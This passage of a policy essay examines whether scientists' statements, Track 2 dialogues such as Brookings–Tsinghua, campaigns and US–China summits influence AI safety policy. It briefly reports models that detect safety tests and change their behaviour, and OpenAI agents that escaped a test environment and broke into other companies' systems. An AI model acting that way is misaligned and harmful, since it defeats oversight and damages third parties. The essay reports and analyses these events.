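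The English original and the official Chinese translation differ in places. The English call for states to "commit to prevention efforts" becomes, in Chinese, a call for them to commit to working together on prevention. Near the end, the stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. The numbers are probably rhetorical, since neither version explains them. But differences in meaning between two language versions of the "legal compact" would cause real trouble.

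Critics often call such statements vague. Al-Sibai, in *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, found the Venice statement clear about what governments should do but "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they would come about. A text that many people must sign tends to lose whatever any of them dislikes. The London statement is partly an exception, because a ministry could draft a rule on DNA screening from it. But it is also narrower. It deals mainly with misuse by criminals and terrorists, which every government fears, and mentions loss of control over AI only briefly.

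Another complaint is that the same people keep signing. The organisers' website lists 47 signatories of the first three statements. Eleven of them signed all three, including the two founders of the Safe AI Forum, and 19 of the 33 Venice signatories had signed before. In September 2025, as the United Nations (UN) General Assembly met, more than 200 people called for international red lines. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that many of them, including Zhang, had signed the earlier proposal. Because of this overlap, an official who reads three such appeals is not hearing from three independent groups of experts.

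Repetition can also hide disagreement among scientists. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among about 400 scientists who signed an open letter in October 2026. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign and sees recent AI security incidents mainly as engineering failures.

Guest and colleagues saw a trade-off between inviting new people, who bring new contacts, and inviting the same people repeatedly, who come to trust each other. They thought the right balance would vary from case to case. Who the regular participants are probably matters more for influencing a government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who signed in Beijing and Venice, advises China's State Council, the country's cabinet. Other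 signatories include an official of Singapore's digital regulator and the chairman of the European committee that drafts AI standards. These people can carry a proposal into a government, but only the organisers have described the briefings, and no official is on record as having used a statement.

### What followed the Bletchley summit

At the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments commissioned a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. Bengio became its chair. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an Expert Advisory Panel. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and the independent experts who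 wrote it had full discretion over its content.

Governments therefore choose advisers but do not approve the text. The British government's edition of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. A minister can cite the report as the work of a panel that included her country's nominee, while another minister in the same government can reject every finding without breaking any commitment. This probably helps countries that disagree about AI policy to stay on the panel. A government's nomination is therefore not evidence that it shares the report's conclusions.

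The first edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, an interim update in October 2025 and the second edition on 3 February 2026. According to a press release (International AI Safety Report, 2026), one main finding is that some models can now detect whether they are being tested and change their behaviour accordingly, which makes safety tests less reliable. Another is that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that a new model might help novices make biological weapons.

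The report makes no specific policy recommendations. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the report's chair said advances in AI were still outpacing ways of managing the risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He hoped the AI summit in India later that month would use the report, but he expected informal coordination there rather than treaties. Leaving out recommendations makes the report harder to dismiss as campaigning. It also makes its influence harder to detect, because there are no recommendations to trace into later laws. The launch press release quotes the British AI minister, but this is weak evidence of influence because his government published the report.

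After Bletchley, AI safety institutes spread. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, describe these as government-backed organisations responsible for reducing AI risks. The first, the British and American institutes, were new government bodies. They test companies' models for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities and do research. Canada, France and India instead each linked existing institutions in a network. China did the same in February 2025, creating a body that mainly represents it abroad. Some institutes concentrate on catastrophic risks and others on more immediate problems such as bias, loss of privacy and child sexual abuse images.

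The summit was not the only possible cause. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed many governments, which could explain why several of them acted at about the same time. It explains less well why they chose the same sort of body, since a worried government could have given more money to its data protection authority or its cybersecurity agency instead. The number of "institutes", and the fact that China's experts openly describe theirs as a counterpart to the others, suggest that countries were copying one another. They often copied the label more than the work, which would make sense if they wanted a seat at international meetings. There is therefore a fairly good case that foreign influence led to the creation of the newer institutes, but only a weak case that it shapes what each of them does at home.

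An institute's usefulness can also depend on a foreign government. CNA reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore government sought a more modest agreement on which research is worth doing. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, its 2025 Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) brought together over 100 experts from 11 countries, including policymakers. They built on Bengio's report. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the aim as showing "substantial consensus" on important technical research areas and starting conversations between scientists, policymakers and companies.

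Rival countries can agree on a research list more easily than on red lines, because a research list doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything. One country can pay for better tests of AI systems without waiting for the other, and both can use the results. But because signing wouldn't require a government to stop anything, an observer could infer little about its policy from its signature. On the four-grade scale, the consensus has produced new language and perhaps some work for institutions.

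Official use of the Singapore Consensus can at least be traced in Singapore. In February 2026, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital affairs, named updating the consensus and improving testing tools as priorities for the next year, according to a summary in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The second edition, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), appeared that July. Among many other topics, it covers how to assess the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Near the front, it sorts research priorities by policy area, which might help officials find them. But Singapore's government is using its own project here, since it convened the conference that produced the consensus.

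Governments elsewhere may want something different from what researchers offer them. Before a UN meeting on AI governance in 2026, six months of consultations drew over 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that only governments put capacity-building (the skills and resources that countries need to use and govern AI) first, while most other groups put safety first.

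### Seven years of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua

Of all these efforts, the talks on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have the strongest claim to have influenced heads of government. At an event recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, said his side feared an arms race in which neither country knew what the other was doing. He said nuclear non-proliferation norms had emerged between two powers before reaching other countries, and he hoped AI norms would do the same.

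Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, traced its dialogue with Brookings to a conference in Beijing in July 2019. Brookings approached the centre's chair, a former vice foreign minister, and the teams first met that October. By January 2025 they had met 11 times, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. The Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute funded the dialogue, and the Berggruen Institute also co-hosted the Venice meeting of scientists.

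For the first few years the teams published nothing. Each side circulated memos before the early rounds, and Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI can fail. He had in mind the reciprocity problem that Guest and colleagues raised. If American officers believe their Chinese counterparts don't understand how unreliable a system is, they have a reason to rush to deploy an unreliable system of their own. The memos showed that both sides understood the unreliability. Meserole believes this helped rebut people who wanted to deploy military AI quickly, but he gave no example of a decision that changed.

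Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford University wrote scenarios for the teams to discuss, and later war games in which Chinese and American participants played on the same side. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. When the two teams took turns proposing scenarios, their different choices showed what each feared most. Guest and colleagues had advised organisers to avoid military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as a contest. But the Brookings teams included nuclear weapons in their first attempt at scenarios and found they could discuss them.

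The teams also wrote a glossary. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared how each government's own agencies define a term, rather than looking for definitions both could accept. This avoids the vagueness that comes from compromise, and it would have caught a discrepancy like the one between the two London texts. The glossary shows where the governments differ but does not resolve those differences.

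The talks also revealed disagreements. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, had the impression that the Chinese participants were more sceptical than the Americans that artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental tasks) would arrive soon, or at all. Dong Ting of the Tsinghua centre agreed that there was a gap and said many Chinese researchers and companies cared more about practical uses. The Chinese signatories of the IDAIS statements, which treat artificial general intelligence as a coming danger, may therefore not be typical of the experts their government consults.

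### Human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already reached the same view and reported it in *Laying the groundwork*, published shortly before the first official American-Chinese talks on AI in May 2024. The timing is therefore consistent with the dialogue having influenced the agreement, and people on both sides could have carried the idea to their governments. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been under secretary of defense for policy under Biden, and a former Chinese vice foreign minister had chaired the Chinese centre.

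Accounts differ on how much credit the dialogue deserves. Kahl said in January 2025 that the teams had found agreement on this principle and were "proud to say" that the presidents had since endorsed it, but he did not claim that the teams had caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation paid for the talks, went further and attributed the progress to the glossary. That is doubtful, because the teams had agreed on nuclear control by spring 2024, when they were still discussing the glossary's first six terms, and they published the glossary in August. *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a later Brookings article, makes the strongest claim, that five years of these discussions had laid the "groundwork" for the decision.

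All of these claims come from people who took part in the dialogue, paid for it or published through Brookings. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, instead presents the nuclear agreement as the most significant result of the official talks, which it otherwise judges "modest". That account has problems too. The official delegations met only once under Biden, and in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) Hass called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

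Other explanations are possible. Xiao mentioned that the five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of discussion, so the governments had another channel for nuclear questions. Neither leader had an obvious reason to want a machine to take over his authority to launch. The experts may also have been reporting what their governments already thought, which is likely when the teams consist largely of former officials and well-connected academics. By the tests used here, the dialogue's influence on the nuclear statement is plausible but unproven. A memo from before November 2024 in which a serving official cited the dialogue would greatly strengthen the case.

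The agreement is also narrower than some descriptions of it. The two governments agreed only to keep the final decision under human control, whereas Sandia National Laboratories describes a promise not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. An AI system could still interpret the radar data that a president sees in the few minutes before deciding, and a false alarm from that system would be close to the accidents in Schneider's scenarios. On the four-grade scale, the statement counts as a change in language, since neither government had to alter a weapon or accept an inspection.

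Some people also claim that unofficial talks put AI on the leaders' agenda. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to start the official dialogue. DefenseScoop (2024) quoted a speaker who said AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven results of that summit without Track 2 dialogues, because officials needed someone to "set the table" on such a complicated subject. One would expect this effect, since experts' work is more likely to decide what officials discuss than what they concede. But the delegations that met six months later apparently did not know what they were there to discuss, which suggests that the unofficial talks had not prepared the subject well.

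### People without a mandate

One complaint about Track 2, or unofficial, meetings is that nobody there can promise anything on behalf of a government. R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an American participant and former official, replied in *From Geneva* that the lack of a mandate is useful, because experts can try out an idea and governments keep "total deniability" if they dislike the result. He added that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of every question. He hoped that unofficial talks produce better ideas than official ones, but did not claim that they have better access.

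This reply is convincing about ideas. It also explains why influence is hard to prove, since governments that can deny having listened to experts seldom say they did. But deniability doesn't help when the aim is to commit a government to something. Kyle Chan of Brookings told China Daily (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026) that official talks matter a great deal because they need "that kind of green light from the top in China". For a long time, unofficial talks did not produce that approval. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, noted that the two governments had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue, although the Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting. In May 2026 Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to begin one.

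Hass and Edelman expected those talks to cover AI-assisted cyberattacks and perhaps biological weapons in the hands of terrorists. The scientists in London had chosen the same two subjects in April and may have influenced the agenda. But by July, as Edelman remarked, everyone was reading about AI and hacking, which explains the match at least as well.

Another worry is that a government may send people to such meetings mainly to find out what the other side knows. Guest and colleagues thought Chinese participants would on average have closer links to their government than Americans have to theirs. They warned foreigners to interpret Chinese remarks with this in mind, and noted that Soviet scientists had been in a similar position at the Pugwash conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons. They also feared that participants might pass on knowledge of how to build more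 powerful AI, and proposed rules against sharing technical details.

Those rules cover know-how. They cannot stop anyone from learning what the other side intends, and the Brookings talks were held so that each side could learn this. A Chinese official who read the American memo on how AI systems fail would have gained intelligence that the Americans wanted him to have.

Participants also risk being accused at home of dealing with an adversary, and Guest and colleagues expected some officials to see the meetings as unauthorised foreign policy. If that happens, the people most concerned about AI safety lose influence with their own governments, a form of negative reverberation. Guest and colleagues suggested reminding critics that rivals have often cooperated to reduce shared dangers, but participants can do little about the wider relationship between their countries. Xiao said in 2025 that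 the talks became harder with each new round of sanctions.

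## Do campaigns that cross borders change national debates?

Scientists can influence policy by meeting a few well-placed officials in private, while campaigners need to reach many people. Campaigners try to make inaction politically risky by collecting signatures, briefing legislators, holding protests and seeking press coverage. They work inside a country, at Putnam's Level II, and can start long before negotiators have drafted an agreement.

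Campaigns that cross borders need demands short enough for a stranger to sign. Short demands keep the same wording from one country to another, which makes a campaign fairly easy to follow. It is much harder to show that a campaign changed a vote, since a legislator who signs a statement may have agreed with it for years.

### The boomerang pattern

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied networks of activists who work across borders, from the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes to the human rights movements of Latin America. Their best-known idea is the "boomerang pattern". According to E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar*, such a network forms when a government blocks local activists, who then ask international organisations for help. Those organisations rally foreign governments or international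 institutions to press the government that blocked the activists. In Argentina in the late 1970s, for example, relatives of people whom the military government had abducted got no help from the courts. They took their evidence to human rights groups abroad, and the United States Congress cut off military aid.

The pattern fits AI badly in most places. Campaigners in Washington, London and Brussels can lobby, publish and protest, and although they have lost arguments and votes, nobody has shut them out. The American and Chinese governments, which campaigners most want to change, are also the hardest for outsiders to pressure. Some people in China certainly cannot get a hearing, but the Chinese who sign international calls on AI can. Xue Lan, for example, advises the government and does not need foreign campaigners to reach it.

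A reversed version of the boomerang model fits better. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes international groups that are blocked in international policy, start a campaign and then recruit local groups to join it. Some calls on AI have grown this way, which leaves open whom they represent, because a local group that adds its name to a finished text has had little say in it.

Campaigns have succeeded in other fields. A research review by Hall et al. cites studies that credit activist networks with helping to change Cold War policy, control weapons and promote human rights. Many of those campaigns could point to victims, such as prisoners or people maimed by landmines. Until 2026, people who warned of losing control of AI mostly had to describe something that had not happened yet.

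### Two letters from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025), but members of the European Parliament working on AI law replied.

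On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement that instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The full text, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, does not say how long the prohibition would last or who would enforce it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on launch day, while the institute claimed over 15,000. The total later passed 50,000.

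The statement's signatories included Prince Harry, former Trump aide Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Bannon is the sort of unexpected messenger Putnam thought persuasive, and a Republican who distrusts scientists may listen to him, but that is one American persuading another. The institute promoted the statement with a similar focus on Americans. Its account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), has a poll of Americans in the headline. A worldwide ban would also need the consent of other publics, and the statement does not say how to measure that consent.

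### Red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines was international from the start. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run it. They launched it on 22 September 2025 with *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross, and on how to enforce them.

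The list of supporters has since grown to more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It includes a chief scientist of OpenAI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Chinese AI company Z.ai and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang. Organisations from Nepal, Nigeria and the Gambia have also signed, which fits the reversed boomerang pattern.

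The list of signatories can be so broad because the organisers left open the hardest question, which is what the red lines should be. They give examples, including the ban on self-copying systems from the scientists' Beijing meeting, but the campaign endorses no particular line, and the organisers expect scientists and diplomats to define them later. A Chinese institute and a Taiwanese official who both sign may therefore have different prohibitions in mind.

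Several legislators also signed, including Brando Benifei, who steered the European Union's AI Act through the European Parliament, and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI safety legislation in California. Both had taken up the subject before the campaign existed, so their signatures help the campaign look respectable but aren't evidence that it persuaded them.

In their published timetable, the organisers hoped that states would endorse the first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would summarise a fuller set, and that a General Assembly resolution or a statement by ministers would open the way to a treaty by December. In their account of events since the launch, they report a workshop in Delhi during the Indian summit, but no endorsement. They held six workshops in five countries within six months, with representatives from Britain, Brazil,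 Canada, Denmark, India, Japan, Singapore and the EU. They list no American or Chinese officials.

Some of their other evidence is weak. They report that the same six areas of risk "surfaced independently" in every workshop, but they convened the workshops, and many of the participants probably knew the campaign's examples. In an answer about events since the launch, they also list Pope Francis, who had died five months before it, among the leaders who have supported binding rules.

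António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Geneva meeting that any agreement must put safety first, especially for children, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Children's safety is one of the campaign's six areas. But Guterres had been calling for a ban on weapons that kill without human control since 2018, so the campaign is unlikely to have given him the idea of limiting AI.

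The organisers answer doubters by pointing to the treaties against landmines (1997) and nuclear weapons (2017), which smaller powers and citizens' groups achieved without the largest military powers. These examples show that a campaign can produce a treaty, but they are less encouraging about its effect, because no state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty. A red-lines treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries where companies build the most capable AI.

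### Employees ask for a brake

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies that build the most advanced models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), more than 1,200 the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had also signed the red-lines call.

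Their one request, which the consultancy SmarterX reproduces, was for the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build more AI. They did not say that anyone should use those tools yet.

The employees had a reason to go to a government, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI backed the employees, saying in a statement that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

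The aim was international, but the statement addressed one government, and the employers named in these accounts are American or British. It is better evidence of a change within one country's industry than of influence across borders.

On 21 July, a week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The journalist Jasmine Sun mistakenly recalled on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that the statement came first. Collecting a thousand names from rival companies probably takes longer than a week, so the break-in may do more to explain why the statement received attention than why the employees wrote it.

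Sun thought the break-in mattered so much because Americans were already furious about data centres. After it, some of them decided that the warnings about uncontrolled AI were real as well. Bernie Sanders on the left and Tucker Carlson on the right ended up on the same side. She added that some people in AI safety had hesitated to court either man, or to build a mass movement at all, because they feared it would do harm.

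By early October, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to an Associated Press-NORC poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026). A single poll cannot show whether opinion changed, and people could hold this view without having heard of any of these letters. josefely lists many reasons why they might want AI to slow down, including electricity use, lost jobs and inequality.

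### Amodei's essay and the lead over China

Amodei went further than the employees' statement in an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators the sort of access an employee has, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. He also wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

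Amodei had not supported the idea of a pause in 2023. He writes that the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling powerful ones, and that studying them was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up AI development and because the Hugging Face attack showed how a swarm of agents can behave. By his own account, events persuaded him, not campaigns. However, the phrase "pacing the frontier" in his title came from the employees' statement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also used the phrase when he agreed with Amodei, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

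Amodei argued that any slowdown within democracies must be "limited by the lead" that their companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes this passage and lists the measures Amodei favours for keeping the lead. Amodei wants the United States to sell China no advanced AI chips or chipmaking equipment, protect its companies better against theft, and crack down on unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. His company, Anthropic, had already argued that democracies must lead in AI.

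Under this condition, American companies with a hypothetical nine-month lead could slow down by up to nine months in total before unrestrained Chinese projects overtook them. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, so the remaining months would have to come from an agreement with Beijing or from a longer lead. He wants both, but the measures that lengthen the lead also give Chinese officials a reason to think the agreement is meant to keep them behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that China would accept any deal that made it permanently second.

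The passage on China may be needed to get a hearing in Washington, where the usual objection to slowing down is that China would not. But audiences elsewhere can read the same essay online. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after such language. The writer, a freelance policy adviser, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat, but concedes that the study was about citizens rather than leaders.

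Amodei's argument may do less harm because he names the Party and not the Chinese people, a distinction that removed the backlash in Gruffydd-Jones's 2016 survey. But most Chinese readers will learn of his argument through state media, which dismissed it as an attempt to hold China back.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) challenges the condition itself. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks what the leading country would be ahead in, since one country may have the best model while the other has more factories and robots, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control, yet assuming when he discusses China that the same systems will obey whichever state owns them. This criticism has some merit, but Amodei could reply that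 both dangers are possible and that he does not know which to expect.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, also has money at stake. Karpf (2026), who does not want Anthropic to set the pace, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A ban on distillation would protect its products whether or not it protected the country. These financial interests do not make the argument about risk wrong, but they give opponents in every country an easy answer to it.

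President Trump rejected a slowdown, and no government has adopted the plan. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, had briefed the council in July 2023 with Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who later signed the red-lines call. These briefings inform ambassadors, but ambassadors take their instructions from their governments.

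### The same method in several capitals

ControlAI and PauseAI do more than gather signatures, and both repeat one approach in several countries.

ControlAI, a London non-profit, meets legislators to explain why some scientists think AI could cause human extinction, and asks them to back a public statement in favour of binding rules on the most powerful systems. In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported that more than 100 British parliamentarians had joined its call. ControlAI has also briefed members of the US Congress.

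Support from a hundred named legislators is better evidence of a campaign's influence than fifty thousand anonymous signatures, because each legislator can vote on laws. Still, a hundred is a small share of the more than 1,400 members of the two British houses. The Labour Party had also promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, before most of this lobbying took place. The campaign may have reminded the Labour members who joined of that promise, or made it easier for them to ask their own government to keep it.

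ControlAI could measure how much its meetings change legislators' views. Legislators who accept a meeting are probably more worried about AI than those who refuse, so comparing these two groups would not isolate the effect of the meetings. If the organisation recorded legislators' views beforehand and invited them in random order, it could compare those it had briefed with those still waiting. This would not show whether the meetings affect legislation.

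PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and now has groups in several countries. Its members want an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can make them safe. They are better known for street protests than for lobbying. PauseAI also signed the red-lines call. In August 2025 it organised a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety promise it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

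This comes closer to Keck and Sikkink's boomerang pattern than anything else here. Campaigners in London used the outcome of a meeting of governments and companies in South Korea against Google in their own country. But the case lacks the step that gave the pattern its force, because no foreign government threatened Google.

### Whose interest does a slowdown serve?

Opponents in both the United States and China accuse people who want to slow down AI companies of serving a foreign power, much as Weinberger accused the antinuclear protesters. In the United States, opponents say a slowdown would help China, and according to ChinaTalk, Trump called the recent push a conspiracy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The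 same proposal can hardly be a plot by both governments. Each side is inferring a motive from who would gain, which one can do with almost any policy.

Senator Ted Cruz made a more specific accusation in November 2024, when he asked the Justice Department about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation that he thought might have needed to register as a foreign agent. American law requires people to register if they do political work at the direction or request of a foreign government, organisation or person. Sharing a foreigner's opinion or working in an allied country is not enough. The centre does research and does not run public campaigns, but the same test would apply to a campaign group.

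Some of these groups receive foreign money. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to create Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has backed ControlAI. American or British opponents can therefore truthfully say that a foreigner pays for part of the campaign. But Tallinn is a private donor from a NATO country who has funded work on AI risk in several countries for many years, so his donations are poor evidence that a hostile state is involved.

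Campaigners have replied in different ways. The organisers of the red-lines call say that cooperation against dangers that cross borders is "the most rational form of national self-interest", and they publish the names of the organisations that run it. Amodei points to his condition about the lead. He wants to deny China chips, so it is hard to accuse him of working for Beijing. This answer protects him in Washington but somewhat damages his standing in China, and campaigners who hope to keep Chinese signatories cannot use it.

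### What foreign groups may do in China

PauseAI could not legally set up a branch in Beijing and campaign as it does in London. Since January 2017, Chinese law has required foreign non-profits that want to work in mainland China either to register an office with the police, with an approved Chinese body as supervisor, or to report a temporary activity carried out with a Chinese partner. The law treats groups from Hong Kong and Taiwan as foreign.

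The law allows foreign groups to work in fields such as science, technology, education and health. It forbids them to carry out or fund political activities, but doesn't define the term. People and organisations in mainland China may not take money from a foreign group that has neither registered nor reported its activity. A joint scientific meeting can fit within these rules, but a campaign to change officials' policy on AI would put everyone involved at serious risk.

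The law governs what foreign groups do inside the mainland, so it probably does not apply to a Chinese professor who signs a letter published in New York. This helps explain why campaigns reach China through well-placed people and established institutes. These people and institutes can raise a subject with officials but have a lot to lose by embarrassing them.

A campaign that makes the same demand everywhere can hold large protests in London, prompt many calls to an American senator's office and help to unseat a member of the European Parliament, but in China it can only gather support from some prominent people. American critics have a point when they say that such campaigns put more pressure on democracies, and this would be true even if every donor were American.

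## Can trade and technology deals buy agreement on AI risk?

Campaigners have to persuade people that AI is dangerous, but trade negotiators can offer something else to the people whose consent they need, which Putnam calls synergistic linkage. This works only if someone whose consent matters opposes the AI commitment or does not care about it, and a foreign government can supply a benefit that this person wants and nobody at home can provide. The commitment and the benefit must also form a single package that people accept or refuse as a whole.

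Trade concessions can win legislators' support for AI commitments when both are in the same treaty. A senator from a cattle state may have no view on whether Washington should tell Beijing about AI accidents. If one treaty covers both beef exports and accident reports, she has to accept the reports to get the exports. If they are in separate documents, she can support the beef deal and ignore the AI one, even if the presidents sign both on the same afternoon.

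Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed both trade and AI at three meetings in 2026 and plan a fourth at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the three meetings produced

The Beijing summit in May was mostly about trade. China promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods each year through 2028, according to a White House fact sheet reported in Roy's *U.S. says China to buy $17 billion of agricultural goods annually* (2026). Daily Sabah's *China commits to buy at least $17B in US agro products annually* (2026) notes that the figure excludes soybeans, which China had already promised to buy in 2025. It also links farmers' interest in the deal to a 65.7 percent fall in American farm exports to China in 2025, to $8.4 billion. Each year's new purchases would be worth about twice that total. The deal also opened the Chinese market to American beef and poultry, according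 to DTN's *China to Buy $17 Billion in Ag Products* (2026).

The two governments created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and agreed in principle to match each other's tariff cuts. On 19 May, a few days after Trump left, a Chinese spokesman confirmed that the presidents had also agreed to start an official dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

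When Xi came to Washington in late September, the two sides chose $30 billion of each other's goods as candidates for lower tariffs. NDTV Profit's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields Coal-Buying Pledge As Tariff Talks Extend* lists farm goods, seafood, timber, cosmetics and medical devices from the United States, and toys, small appliances, holiday decorations and children's car seats from China. The White House said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and again in 2028. China's official summary endorsed the trade results but did not mention coal. The governments also extended their tariff truce by two months (The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026)), to 10 January 2027.

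The United States and China agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official wordings, which nearly match. The main difference is that the American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese version uses "AI".

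The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced almost nothing on trade. Trump wanted Xi to "do more for our farmers", according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The Board of Trade had held its first meeting, by video, only six days before. The Shenzhen meeting produced more announcements about AI. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on it, and Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on television that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military decisions that use AI.

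Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI is broader than the 2024 agreement in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also weaker in form, because neither government put it in a written statement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The governments have yet to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation would be enough (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

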